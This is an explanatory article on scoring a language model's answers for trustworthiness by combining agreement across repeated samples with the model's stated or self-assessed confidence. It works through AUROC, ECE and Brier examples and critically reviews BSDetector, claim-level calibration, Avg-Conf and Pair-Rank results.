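# Combining sample agreement with a language model's stated confidence

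## What are the two signals, and how is a confidence score judged?

A large language model is a program that answers a question by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so people who rely on it want a confidence score that indicates how far to trust each answer. Researchers can get such a score without looking inside the model, either by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree, or by asking it how sure it is. A *combined score* merges these two signals into one number to try to separate right answers from wrong ones better than either signal does alone.

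### Sampling, and why only the text is on offer

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gives the same answer. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers can differ.

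The *temperature*, T, controls how random sampling is. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at T = 1, but become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Many prompts also use *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets the model to write short reasoning steps before its final answer. Asked how many cars are in a car park that had three before two more arrived, the model writes 3 + 2 = 5 and then answers 5. Every step involves fresh draws, so two samples can take different routes to the same answer. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, have had extra training to write long chains of reasoning, in which they try alternatives and revise earlier steps.

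Token probabilities could also be a source of confidence, but most users of closed models cannot get them, because the company runs the model on its own machines and sends back only text. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and had to leave its temperature at 1.0. Token probabilities also measure how naturally each word follows the last, rather than whether the sentence is true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which reads naturally but is false. Agreement and stated confidence need only the text, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of methods for catching false answers, sort text-only methods into these same two groups.

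### Agreement

*Agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer as the one a researcher wants to score. The *sample budget*, K, is the number of answers sampled for one question. The agreement of an answer y is then

A(y) = (number of the K samples whose final answer is y) / K

The seventh decimal digit of √2 is 5, but GPT-4o mini answered 6 when Shorinwa and colleagues asked. If five samples gave 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6, the agreement scores would be A(5) = 3/5 = 0.6 and A(6) = 2/5 = 0.4, however much the reasoning behind the answers differed. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so researchers replace the count with the average similarity between the scored answer and the samples. The result then depends on which similarity measure they choose.

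Agreement is coarse, with only K possible values if the scored answer is one of the K samples. With K = 2, those values are 0.5 and 1, so many questions tie. A larger K refines the scale, but each extra sample requires another run of the model. Xiong and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 13 and found that the improvement became marginal as K grew. Taking more samples doesn't fix a *repeated error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. If all five runs had returned 6, the wrong digit would have had an agreement of 1.

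### Stated confidence

*Stated confidence* is the model's written estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and it comes in two forms. A *stated percentage* is a number the model gives along with its own answer. The simplest prompt in Xiong and colleagues is "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." A *self-assessment* is the model's rating of an answer included in a separate prompt. Xiong and colleagues open a new chat session, show the question with a possible answer, and ask, "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" The rating can be a percentage or true or false.

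The separate prompt is based on an analogy with people, who often spot mistakes in others' work more easily than in their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provides some support for it. The paper compares a model's confidence in an answer when it appears as the model's own reply and when the user supplies it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more confident in answers presented as its own, by 0.10 when it stated a percentage and by 0.36 when the researchers read off the probability it gave to "true". On four-option questions, the models' confidences in the options added up to more than 100% on average, whichever method the researchers used.

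Stated confidence takes one run, or two for a self-assessment. It can be any value from 0 to 100%, but in practice the values cluster near the top and sometimes reach 100%. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model outputs a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, followed by the claim that it is "100% confident".

Both signals, in their present form, date from 2022. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took the majority answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer tracked accuracy, and proposed using it to measure uncertainty. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models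 at Anthropic propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The judgement improved when the prompt also included many of the model's own samples, which already combines the two signals. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence with its answers to elementary maths questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) obtained stated confidences without fine-tuning by prompting for several best guesses and a probability for each.

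### Three measures, worked on six answers

Researchers judge a confidence score by asking the model questions with known answers, marking each response 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and comparing the marks with the scores. Here are six made-up responses, three right and three wrong, with two scores for each.

| Answer | Outcome | Stated percentage | Agreement (K = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | 1.00 | 1.0 |
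| b | right | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| c | right | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| d | wrong | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| e | wrong | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| f | wrong | 0.85 | 0.2 |

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half, and 0.5 is chance level. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. On the stated percentages, the right answer scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. On agreement, answer a scores higher than e and f and ties with d, a repeated error. Answers b and c each score higher than e and f but lower than d. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.72.

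*Calibration* is a separate property. Scores are calibrated if answers given confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The **expected calibration error (ECE)** measures how far scores are from this. The answers are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. With bins 0.1 wide, the stated percentages of a, b and c fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.967 and accuracy is 1, a gap of 0.033. Those of d, e and f fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 (including 0.9), where mean confidence is 0.867 and accuracy is 0, a gap of 0.867. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.033 + ½ × 0.867 = 0.45.

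The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It needs no bins. For the stated percentages it is (0² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.90² + 0.85² + 0.85²) / 6 = 0.38.

| Measure | Stated percentage | Agreement | 0.5 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

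The stated percentages rank the six answers perfectly, but every answer given 85% is wrong, and the percentages have a worse Brier score than a rule that gives every answer 0.5. Because the order is right, a simple correction works here. Subtracting 0.80 from each stated percentage and multiplying by 5 lowers the Brier score to 0.08 and leaves the AUROC at 1. With real answers, nobody knows the right correction in advance.

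The last column shows the opposite failure, a perfect ECE with confidence scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This happens with real models too. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting got 93.6% of GSM8K right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to find the mistakes.

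ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Bins 0.2 wide would put all six stated percentages in one bin and give 0.42, compared with 0.45 for the narrower bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify that choice. They prefer the Brier score because only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it, and they think AUROC is less useful for deployment because it ignores the size of the confidence scores. That objection to AUROC is fair if somebody is going to read the score, but it matters much less if the score only decides which answers a person checks first.

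### How the stated numbers bunch, 2023 to 2026

The stated percentages in the table are between 85% and 100% because real ones often are. In 2023 tests by Xiong and colleagues on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, most values were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4 did best, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, which is near chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

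Reasoning models state a wider range of confidence scores than ordinary chat models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models place each answer in one of ten confidence bins. On trivia questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the two bins centred on 85% and 95%. A reasoning model built on the same base used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%. The reasoning model's ECE was 0.042, against 0.129 for the chat model, but its AUROC was hardly better, at 0.782 against 0.769. Other reasoning models had a larger AUROC advantage over their chat counterparts, such as 0.777 against 0.675 for two GLM models.

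Six reasoning models, each tested on six datasets, were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. That count deserves a little caution because two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures in every column of the main results, which looks like a copying error. The proposed explanation, that considering alternatives and backtracking improves calibration, is more convincing. When the researchers removed the alternatives and backtracking from one model's reasoning and asked again, its ECE on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and its AUROC fell to 0.734.

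*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) overstates this work when it summarises it as showing that the stated confidence of modern reasoning models is well calibrated. On harder factual questions, the same six models had ECEs between 0.195 and 0.288.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, five of them reasoning models from 2025. Across all the question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one test, LifeEval, a model guesses a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gives the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. Reasoning models were better calibrated on this test, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for chat models. Of the confidences that reasoning models stated, 61.1% were multiples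 of five, against 91.4% for chat models, but the share varied widely among reasoning models, from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. As a group, the eleven models also adjusted their confidence too little when the allowed error changed. They stated 34.2% on the one-year version, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the twenty-year version, where it was 92.0%.

However, according to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the experiments in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high. This may be compatible with the previous finding, because the 2025 experiments had models predict the confidence labels of statements in the ClimateX dataset rather than rate their own answers. Yoon and colleagues also found that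 forcing a model to reason for longer did not reliably improve its calibration.

The wording of the request also matters, perhaps as much as the type of model. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of the uncertain cases when it had to give a number, compared with 14% when it could answer in words. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence scores from two prompt formats, below the study's preset minimum of 0.60 for a stable quantity. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence also varied strongly across types of task and model.

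Developers have published little about how well calibrated their newer systems are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

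## How does a weighted average of agreement and self-assessment work?

The simplest combined score is a weighted average of the two signals:

C = βO + (1 − β)S

O is the answer's agreement with repeated samples, S is the model's self-assessment of the answer, and β is the *weight*, the share of the average that goes to agreement. The score is agreement alone at β = 1 and self-assessment alone at β = 0.

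BSDetector is an early example of a method for flagging wrong or speculative answers. Chen and Mueller introduced it in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model* (2023) and published a revised version, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2024), at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The method needs no labelled answers and works on closed models.

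### From eight runs to one number

BSDetector runs the model eight times per question. One problem from the 2024 version is to find the number of red blocks in a tower of 32, where 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. The answer is 32 − 4 − 8 = 20.

The first run uses the question as the user typed it, at temperature 0. The reply is the *reference answer*, which is shown to the user and scored. Suppose this answer is 20.

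The next five runs are samples at temperature 1. Their prompt also asks for a step-by-step explanation before the answer, because Chen and Mueller wanted more variety than temperature alone provides. They tried adding made-up context and asking the model to adopt a persona, but report that this chain-of-thought prompt worked best. Suppose four samples end in 20 and one ends in 16.

BSDetector then compares each sample with the reference answer in two ways. An exact-match check gives r = 1 if they are identical and r = 0 otherwise. A contradiction classifier, a small model trained for a task called natural language inference, takes both texts and estimates the probabilities that one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The similarity s is 1 minus the probability of a contradiction, averaged over both orders of the two texts because the order can affect the result. The two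 numbers merge into

o = αs + (1 − α)r

and O is the mean of o over the five samples.

The classifier handles free text, where exact match rarely works, and exact match handles single-word answers, where the classifier is unreliable, probably because such answers were rare in its training data. One weakness of the formula for s is that a sample that neither supports nor contradicts the reference answer, such as an evasive reply, gets an s close to 1 and counts as agreement.

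The last two runs produce the self-assessment. The first follow-up prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and the model chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". The second contains the question "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" and the same options. The three options score 1, 0 and 0.5, and S is the mean of the two scores. Chen and Mueller chose fixed options because ratings from 0 to 100 were nearly always above 90. Xiong and colleagues saw the same bunching.

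With invented classifier scores and α = 0.8, the samples for the tower question look like this:

| Sample | Final answer | s | r | o = 0.8s + 0.2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.936 |

O is the mean of the last column, 0.784, close to the 0.8 that a plain count of matching answers would give. If the model's verdicts are "correct" and then "I am not sure", S = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. With β = 0.7, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.774. In real examples from Chen and Mueller, GPT-3.5's correct answer that the pancreas produces insulin scored 0.839, and its wrong answer that the two stars on Syria's flag are red scored 0.209.

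### The choice of weights

The values 0.8 and 0.7 come from the 2023 version, which writes the formula as C = (1 − w₂)O + w₂S. It sets w₂ to 0.3, which corresponds to β = 0.7, and gives the classifier a weight of 0.8 in the similarity. It advises a larger w₂, the weight on S, the more one trusts the model to assess its own answers.

The 2024 version switched to C = βO + (1 − β)S but kept the advice to raise the weight, now β, the more one trusts the self-assessment. Raising β reduces the self-assessment's share, so β should instead increase with trust in agreement. The 2024 version doesn't state the values of α and β either. Its AUROC figures are identical to those of 2023, so the weights were presumably the same.

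Neither version explains where 0.7 came from or reports results for other values of β, and the best value for newer reasoning models could well be different. A β of 0.7 happens to give every run after the first about the same influence, since each of the five samples controls 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 of the score and each of the two verdicts controls 0.3 / 2 = 0.15.

Giving agreement a weight of β = 0.7 limits how much self-assessment can do about a repeated error. If all five samples repeat a wrong reference answer, so that O = 1, and the model then marks the answer incorrect both times, the combined score is still 0.7. A right answer with an agreement of 0.5 that the model marks correct both times scores only 0.65, so it ranks below the error. With β = 0.5, the error would score 0.5 and the right answer 0.75. Chen and Mueller add self-assessment because a model may consistently give the same nonsensical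 answer, which agreement can't detect. That is a good reason to add it, but also a reason to consider a weight on agreement lower than 0.7.

### AUROC results

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with four sets of questions: GSM8K and SVAMP (both maths word problems), CSQA (multiple-choice questions that need everyday reasoning) and TriviaQA (open trivia questions). The answer key for TriviaQA doesn't list every acceptable answer, so they also checked those answers by hand.

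The table gives the AUROC of BSDetector and three baselines. The first baseline is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which was available only for Text-Davinci-003. The second, called temperature sampling in the paper, uses the contradiction classifier to measure agreement. The third is BSDetector's self-assessment S on its own.

| Model | Questions | Self-assessment | Sampling baseline | Token probabilities | BSDetector |
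|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-003 | GSM8K | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 | 0.867 |
| | CSQA | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.743 |
| | SVAMP | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.936 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 0.831 | 0.660 | n/a | 0.951 |
| | CSQA | 0.506 | 0.583 | n/a | 0.769 |
| | SVAMP | 0.839 | 0.671 | n/a | 0.927 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.655 | 0.689 | n/a | 0.817 |

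BSDetector has the highest AUROC in every row, beating the best baseline by 0.059 to 0.268. These are very large gains for a weighted average, and one row looks suspicious. On CSQA with Text-Davinci-003, sampling and self-assessment are both barely better than chance, at 0.540 and 0.539, but BSDetector gets 0.743. Averaging two nearly useless scores seems unlikely to produce such a good one.

The likely explanation is that BSDetector's agreement score is much better than the baseline's. The sampling baseline lacks BSDetector's chain-of-thought prompt and exact-match check as well as its self-assessment. The table has no column for BSDetector's agreement score (O) without self-assessment (S), which would isolate the gain from combining the two signals. Chen and Mueller could have computed it from data they already had.

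The paper also reports GPT-3.5 Turbo's results without the chain-of-thought prompt. This is the closest to a fair comparison, because the samples then come from the same kind of prompt as in the baseline.

| Questions | Better of the two single signals | BSDetector without chain of thought | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 (self-assessment) | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| CSQA | 0.583 (sampling) | 0.665 | 0.769 |
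| SVAMP | 0.839 (self-assessment) | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 (sampling) | 0.792 | 0.817 |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain comes from the chain-of-thought prompt, which adds 0.114, while everything else adds 0.006. On TriviaQA, the prompt adds 0.025 and everything else adds 0.103. The gains in the middle column don't come from the combination alone, because BSDetector still uses the exact-match check there and the sampling baseline doesn't. Removing exact match from the full method lowers the AUROC by between 0.023 and 0.059. The evidence that combining the signals helps is therefore fairly good for TriviaQA and weak for the maths problems.

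### Weak answers checked against better ones

BSDetector uses a chain-of-thought prompt for the samples but not for the reference answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 47% of GSM8K right with the plain prompt and 71% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The samples are therefore more likely to be right than the reference answer, and disagreement between them may have little to do with how uncertain the model is.

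If the chain-of-thought samples were always right, they would serve as an answer key, and agreement with them would separate right reference answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. But we could not learn from the resulting AUROC whether a model's agreement with itself reveals its errors.

If this were the full explanation, the chain-of-thought prompt should improve the AUROC most where it improves accuracy most. That holds on three of the four sets. The prompt raises accuracy by 24 points on GSM8K, 3 on SVAMP and 2 on TriviaQA, and raises the AUROC by 0.114, 0.045 and 0.025 respectively. But on CSQA, accuracy rises by only 2 points, from 72% to 74%, while the AUROC rises by 0.104. More varied samples, the explanation Chen and Mueller prefer, may matter more on that set.

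Users who can generate five chain-of-thought samples can easily avoid the mismatch by using chain of thought for the reference answer too. On GSM8K, that would fix many of the errors BSDetector was meant to catch, and the remaining errors would probably be harder to detect. Chen and Mueller don't report an AUROC for this setting, but they do report that choosing the highest-scoring of five candidate answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 47% to 70% with the plain prompt and only from 71% to 73% with chain of thought.

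### Similarity measures and the number of samples

Chen and Mueller also tested three simpler replacements for BSDetector's similarity measure, again on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The second turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. The third uses the contradiction classifier without exact match, which is the same as setting α = 1.

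| Questions | BSDetector (classifier and exact match) | Classifier only | Embeddings | Word overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.951 | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| CSQA | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| SVAMP | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.917 |
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.642 | 0.650 |

Chen and Mueller conclude from these figures that their similarity measure is essential. That is right on TriviaQA, where two correct answers can share few words, but on CSQA plain word overlap beats the full method by 0.088 and embeddings beat it by 0.080. This is probably because the classifier is unreliable on very short answers, which is the reason they give for adding exact match. With α = 0.8, the classifier makes up 80% of the similarity score even on multiple-choice questions, where comparing the chosen options would be enough. An α close to 0 would make more sense for those questions,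 and an α close to 1 would suit free text.

Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 10 raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.961 on GSM8K, from 0.769 to 0.802 on CSQA and from 0.927 to 0.937 on SVAMP. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.817 to 0.814, contrary to the paper's statement that ten samples did better on every dataset. The paper also claims that the sampling baseline remains worse than BSDetector even with twice as many samples, but the table it cites contains only BSDetector's results, so no published figures support the claim.

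### Similarity for long answers

Most of these tests used short answers, for which a single score works well enough. A biography or a legal draft can be mostly right and still contain a false date. Chen and Mueller did use BSDetector to help lawyers draft documents. In one example, the model's incorrect reply that a document didn't contain the requested information scored 0.04. A usable contract clause scored 0.94. They add that users of a chat application found the scores helpful on long text, but give no figures.

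Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, tested four ways to measure the similarity of two long answers:

- A second language model rates how similar the two answers are overall.
- The second model takes each sentence of the first answer and checks whether the other answer contains a similar statement.
- A classifier first picks out the sentences that make factual claims, and only those go through the check.
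- A program extracts the names of people, places and other entities and measures how many the answers share.

They chose an agreement measure for each of four tasks, asked each model for ten answers per question, and measured how well the first answer agreed with the other nine. For the self-assessment, the model rated its answer ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4 graded the answers, except on QAMPARI, where the answer is a list of names that a program can check. The table shows the correlation between confidence and correctness, averaged over five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

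| Task | Similarity measure chosen | Agreement by word overlap | Agreement by chosen measure | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | factual claims | 0.271 | 0.468 | 0.163 |
| QAMPARI (lists of names) | shared names | 0.386 | 0.391 | 0.219 |
| ELI5 (simple explanations) | overall rating | 0.167 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| CNNDM (news summaries) | sentences | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.192 |

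Measuring agreement by factual claims instead of shared words made it far more informative on ASQA. Agreement clearly beat self-assessment on the two factual tasks. On explanations and summaries, self-assessment was slightly ahead, and all the correlations were low. Huang and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to define for open-ended answers, since two good explanations of the same thing can have little in common.

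They also averaged the two signals on ASQA. As the weight moved from all agreement to all self-assessment, the correlation rose and then fell, so some mixture did better than either signal alone. Mixing didn't improve their selective F1 score, which measures how well a confidence threshold picks out the good answers. They show these results only as curves and don't recommend a weight.

### Averaging claim by claim

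Huang and colleagues check individual claims to measure similarity, but they still produce a single distribution of confidence scores for the whole answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives every claim its own combined score. GPT-4o splits each long answer into *atomic claims*, which each state a single fact, and marks each claim true or false using Wikipedia and Google Search.

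To measure agreement, the researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, then checks whether each sample supports the claim, and the share that do is the claim's agreement. They also tried leaving out samples that don't mention the claim. Suppose 8 of the 20 samples support a claim, 1 contradicts it and 11 don't mention it. Counting every sample gives 8/20 = 0.4, and leaving out the 11 gives 8/9 = 0.89. Counting every sample worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.831 against 0.642 when Llama 3 8B wrote biographies. A claim's absence from other samples therefore seems to be evidence against it.

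The model assesses its own claim by either rating its confidence from 0 to 10 or judging the claim true or false. In the second case, the self-assessment score is the probability of the token "True", which closed models rarely provide. The combined score for a claim is a weighted average of its agreement and self-assessment scores, with the weight tuned on separate labelled data.

The researchers think this average misses how much the two signals disagree. With equal weights, scores of 0 and 1 average to 0.5, and so do scores of 0.4 and 0.6, although the first pair disagrees much more. They propose two corrections that penalize disagreement, both based on the difference d between self-assessment and agreement. AdjustedAlpha shifts the weight by γd, where γ is a small constant such as 0.1, so the new score equals the old average minus γd². This gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the pair 0 and 1, and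 0.5 − 0.004 = 0.496 for 0.4 and 0.6. DampedFusion multiplies the average by 1 − k|d|, with k around 0.02.

The next table shows the claim-level AUROC for three small open models on biographies and on two broader question sets, LongFact and WildHallu. The last column gives the better of the two corrections in each case.

| Model | Questions | Agreement | Self-assessment | Weighted average | With disagreement penalty |
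|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Biographies | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| | LongFact | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| | WildHallu | 0.820 | 0.798 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| Mistral 7B | Biographies | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| | LongFact | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| | WildHallu | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2 7B | Biographies | 0.838 | 0.755 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| | LongFact | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
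| | WildHallu | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

Unlike Chen and Mueller's table, this experiment isolates the effect of adding self-assessment, because the agreement score is the same with or without it. The weighted average beats agreement alone in all nine rows, by between 0.009 and 0.050 and by 0.023 on average. These gains are far smaller than those in the BSDetector table. Combining two kinds of self-assessment didn't help in the same way, which suggests that the benefit comes from mixing different kinds of signal.

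The two corrections have the best AUROC only for Llama 3, although the researchers claim that they consistently perform best. In three of the other six rows, the plain average is ahead of both corrections, and in the remaining three it's behind by 0.003 or less. Differences this small could easily be noise, especially since the researchers found a 6.4% error rate when they checked 30 of GPT-4o's claim breakdowns and verdicts by hand.

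The corrections look more useful for calibration. On biographies, Llama 3's ECE was 0.109 with the plain average, slightly worse than the 0.100 for agreement alone. It fell to 0.041 with AdjustedAlpha and 0.050 with DampedFusion. If k was 0.02, damping would lower each score by at most 2%, which is too little to explain DampedFusion's improvement. Tuning probably selected a larger constant or a different weight.

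Averaging claim-level scores can also produce a better score for the whole answer. When Llama 3 rated every claim in each biography and the researchers averaged the ratings, the averages had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the biographies' accuracy, compared with 0.405 for a single rating of each whole biography.

The method takes a lot of computation, however. Checking 30 claims against 20 samples requires 600 support checks, on top of generating the samples and self-assessments. Agreement scores are also higher for vague claims. The claim that a person "is famous" may recur in sample after sample, while details about their career vary more. A biography that sticks to generalities will therefore look more trustworthy than one that gives the dates and places a reader might want to check.

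## How can stated confidence be counted inside the vote?

Stated confidence can be counted inside the vote by asking the model for a percentage with every sample and weighting each answer's vote by it, so that a sample at 90% counts for more than one at 50%. A weighted average instead measures agreement and confidence separately and merges them at the end. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for counting confidence inside the vote in 2023, Avg-Conf and Pair-Rank.

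### Avg-Conf

Suppose a model gives K answers to a question, each with a stated percentage. The score of an answer y is

Avg-Conf(y) = (sum of the percentages of the samples that answer y) / (sum of the percentages of all K samples)

If m samples answer y, the top of the fraction is m times their mean confidence, and the bottom is K times the mean confidence of all the samples. Since m / K is the agreement A(y),

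Avg-Conf(y) = A(y) × (mean confidence of the samples that answer y) / (mean confidence of all samples)

The stated percentages only supply a correction factor for agreement. If the model always states the same percentage, the factor is 1 and the final score is plain agreement.

Take five samples, three giving answer A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and two giving answer B at 0.95 each.

| Score for answer A | Calculation | Value |
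|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 / 5 | 0.600 |
| Avg-Conf | 2.6 / 4.5 | 0.578 |
| Equal-weight average of agreement and mean confidence | (0.600 + 0.867) / 2 | 0.733 |

Avg-Conf is slightly below agreement because the samples for B have slightly higher confidence than those for A. The equal-weight average is much higher because it directly includes the mean confidence in A, 0.867.

A minority answer can also win. If the three samples for A each have a stated confidence of 0.5 and the two for B each have 0.95, A's total is 1.5 and B's is 1.9. B then wins with a score of 0.56, although its agreement is only 0.4. But two votes beat three only if their mean confidence is more than 1.5 times as high, and that ratio can't exceed 1.25 when all the stated confidences lie between 80% and 100%, as they usually did in 2023. In that case, an answer with three votes out of five scores between 0.545 and 0.652,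 and one with four votes scores between 0.762 and 0.833. These ranges don't overlap, so Avg-Conf ranks answers in the same order as agreement does and only separates those with equal agreement.

However, Avg-Conf can't distinguish between unanimous answers with different stated confidence. If all five samples agree at 30% confidence, the score is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, the same as for five samples at 95%. The equal-weight average of agreement and stated confidence would give 0.65 and 0.975. Avg-Conf therefore gives a repeated error the top score even if the stated confidence is low every time. This is a serious flaw, since repeated errors are the main reason to add stated confidence to agreement.

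### Pair-Rank

Pair-Rank uses only the order of the model's guesses, not the percentages. It needs the prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for several best guesses, so that each sample is a ranked list.

Xiong and colleagues assume that each list comes from drawing answers without replacement from an unknown distribution P, which gives every answer a probability. Probable answers then tend to appear early. Consider the moment when either u or v is drawn for the first time. The answers already drawn are out of the running, which scales up the chances of u and v by the same factor, and that factor cancels. The probability that u comes before v is therefore

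P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

Pair-Rank chooses the P that makes the observed orders most likely, by minimising

− Σ log [ P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)) ]

over all samples and all pairs in which u comes before v, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Statisticians use the same formula, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model, to rank players from the results of their games.

Suppose three samples rank the guesses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A comes first in three of the five samples, so its agreement is 0.6. But the best fit is P(A) = 0.38, P(B) = 0.51 and P(C) = 0.11, and B wins because no sample ranks it below second. If the last two samples had ranked the guesses B, A, C, the fitted P(A) would have been 0.6, equal to its agreement.

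The lower guesses are extra evidence that a plain count ignores. They can't reveal a repeated error, though, because if every list starts with the same answer, the fit pushes that answer's probability towards 1, even if it is wrong.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xiong and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-4, using the ranked-guess prompt and five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Their six question sets were GSM8K, professional law, date understanding, sports understanding, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need multi-step everyday reasoning) and business ethics.

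| Questions | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: Avg-Conf | AUROC: Pair-Rank | ECE: agreement | ECE: Avg-Conf | ECE: Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 | 0.048 | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| Law | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Dates | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| Sports | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.028 |
| StrategyQA | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
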